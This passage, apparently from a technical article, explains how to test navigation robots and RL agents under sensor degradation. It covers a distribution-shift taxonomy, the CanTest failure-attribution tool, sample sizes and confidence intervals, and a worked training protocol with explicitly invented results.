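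The experiment is easier with robots, because two robots can have identical cameras. One group of agents would train with a narrow camera from the start, and another would switch to it after training with a wide one. Both would then practise with the narrow camera until they stopped improving. If both groups reached the same level, the order of training would not matter. If the group that switched stayed ahead, early training with the narrow camera might have done lasting damage, as early blur did to Kleinman and colleagues' networks.

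### Specifying the change and locating the error

Experiments are hard to compare when "robust to distribution shift" can refer to a dirty lens, a slippery floor or a new starting point. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers specify which of five parts of the interaction changed: where the agent starts, how states produce observations, how the agent carries out its policy, how actions change the world, or how rewards arise. Sensor degradation changes how states produce observations, which the paper writes as p(o | s), the probability of an observation *o* in a state *s*.

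The taxonomy also classifies changes by when they happen. A change can come between training and use, as when a robot trained with a clean lens starts work with a dirty one, or during use, as when mud hits the lens halfway through a job, and the same robot can undergo both. An agent that keeps learning may recover from either, so Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate drop in performance separately from the recovery. Their adaptation score combines performance before and after the change, final performance, and the speed and size of the recovery.

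The individual measurements are more useful than the combined score for separating exposure from capacity. A quick but incomplete recovery and a slow but full one could get similar scores, but only the first suggests a possible sensor limit. The framework is also largely untested on sensors. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for their comparison had changed how states produce observations. They also leave open how to identify an unknown change from an agent's behaviour.

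A second tool looks for the error inside the agent. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, developed CanTest for navigation agents that follow written instructions. It generates instructions that are likely to cause failures, then checks four abilities at each step:

| Ability | What CanTest compares |
|---|---|
| Perception | The objects the agent reports, with those found by a separate image-labelling model |
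| Memory | The agent's description of what it has seen, with a record of earlier views |
| Planning | The agent's intended route, with the route of an expert program that has the full map |
| Decision | The action the agent takes, with the action it had planned |

CanTest attributes each failure to one decisive error. For an agent called ApexNav, it found on average about 72 failures due to perception, 66 to memory, 53 to planning and 60 to decisions. Using the checks to correct the errors turned between 81% and 97% of the failed attempts into successes, which is good evidence that the errors mattered.

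If an agent misses a door in a blurred image, running the labelling model on both that image and a clean copy would help show why. If the model finds the door only in the clean copy, the blur might have removed the necessary information. If it finds the door in both, the information was still there.

The planning check can also be misleading when sensors degrade. The expert program has access to the whole map, so an agent that sensibly turns to look around will seem to be planning badly. Some failures that CanTest attributes to planning may therefore be caused by a lack of information.

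### How many runs and attempts are enough

Two agents trained in the same way can end up with different policies, because training involves chance. More test attempts can't correct for an unlucky training run. If *k* is the number of runs, *n* the number of attempts with each trained agent, *p* the success rate and σ the standard deviation between runs, the standard error of the average success rate is roughly

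√( σ²/k + p(1 − p)/(k × n) )

Suppose *p* is 70% and σ is 5 points. Testing one agent 1,000 times gives a standard error of 5.2 points, while testing five agents 200 times each gives 2.7 points. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, and Luo and colleagues used either 5 or 12 runs.

Detecting an interaction takes more data than a simple comparison because the estimate combines four uncertain success rates instead of two. An experiment needs about 330 attempts per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two success rates near 70%, and about 660 attempts in each of four conditions for the same chance of detecting a 10-point interaction. These estimates ignore differences between runs. Using the same routes for every agent usually reduces the number of attempts needed.

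Trials on real robots are often far smaller. If a robot fails all *n* attempts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 50 | 7% |
| 100 | 4% |

A robot that fails five times in five attempts could still have a true success rate of about 50%. The upper end of the exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for that rate falls below 5% only after 72 straight failures.

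Small trials can still establish a large difference. CAP's robot climbed stairs in all five attempts with its camera covered and failed all five at the gap. If the stairs and the gap were equally difficult, a split this extreme in either direction would occur by chance only about 0.8% of the time. PROOF's puzzling result on stairs, two successes in five attempts with motion blur but five in five with blank images, is much weaker evidence. A difference this large would occur about one time in six even if the two conditions were equally difficult.

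### A worked protocol for a navigation robot

The following example, with invented results, combines several of these designs. A delivery robot with a colour camera and a depth sensor has to reach a named room in offices it has not visited before. Its engineers want to know whether to retrain it for blurred images or buy better sensors.

They train three groups of agents:

- The clean group always has two working sensors.
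- The mixed group spends a third of its training with both sensors working, a third with a blurred camera, and a third with a blurred camera and no depth.
- The impaired group always has a blurred camera and no depth.

Each group has five separately trained agents with the same network and the same amount of tuning. Training continues until doubling its length adds less than one point. Every agent then attempts the same 200 routes in each of four test conditions, for 12,000 attempts in total. One of the conditions, inverted colours, is new to all the agents.

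| Training group | Both sensors clear | Inverted colours | Blurred camera | Blurred camera, no depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 62% | 55% | 20% |
| Mixed | 88% | 71% | 85% | 48% |
| Impaired | 46% | 40% | 47% | 52% |

With a blurred camera and working depth, the exposure gap is 30 points (85 − 55) and the residual gap is 5 (90 − 85), so most of the original loss was avoidable. The mixed group did slightly worse than the clean group with clear sensors, so its advantage with the blurred camera isn't due to better training in general. The agents may have learned to read blurred images or to rely on depth instead. Training another group with depth but no camera would show which.

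Losing depth as well is more serious. The impaired group trained for exactly this condition and scores 52%, so the exposure gap is 32 points and the residual gap is 38. The mixed group's 48% is not clearly worse, because the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 3.4 points if runs typically differ by 4 points.

The clean group lost 28 points with inverted colours, although the images contained the same information. Either the colours were too unfamiliar or the network can't handle them. If fine-tuning on inverted images brought success back to about 90%, unfamiliarity would explain the drop.

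With both sensors clear, the impaired group scored 46% and the mixed group scored 88%, so the sensors were adequate. The impaired agents had never learned to use depth or sharp images, and repairing their sensors would not help without further training.

The engineers next repeat the clean and impaired training with a larger network and a longer memory to see whether the residual gap of 38 points shrinks. Success rises from 90% to 92% with clear sensors and from 52% to 64% with the blurred camera and no depth. The residual gap falls to 28 points, so at least 10 points of the original gap came from the smaller network and shorter memory. If people steering the robot through the same blurred camera then succeeded in 80% of attempts, a better policy could recover at least another 16 points. If nobody could beat 64%, the cause of the remaining gap would still be uncertain, since a better policy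 might exist.

Other results would call for different conclusions:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Training with the fault restores nearly all success | The fault was unfamiliar, or the agent learned to compensate | Test a new fault, and remove the other sensor |
| Training with the fault helps equally with clear sensors | Better or longer training in general | Give the clean group the same training effort |
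| Training with the fault makes the agent worse at handling it | Training failed | Start from a clean-trained agent and add the fault gradually |
| Both groups do badly with the fault | Missing information, a weak network or poor training | Try a larger network, longer training and human control |
| The agent handles practised faults but not new ones | It learned those particular faults | Train on more varied faults, and test on another new one |

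Given the results in the first table, the engineers should add blurred images to the robot's training before they buy a better camera. A spare depth sensor may still be worth the money, because even the agents that had practised without depth data did far worse when it was missing.
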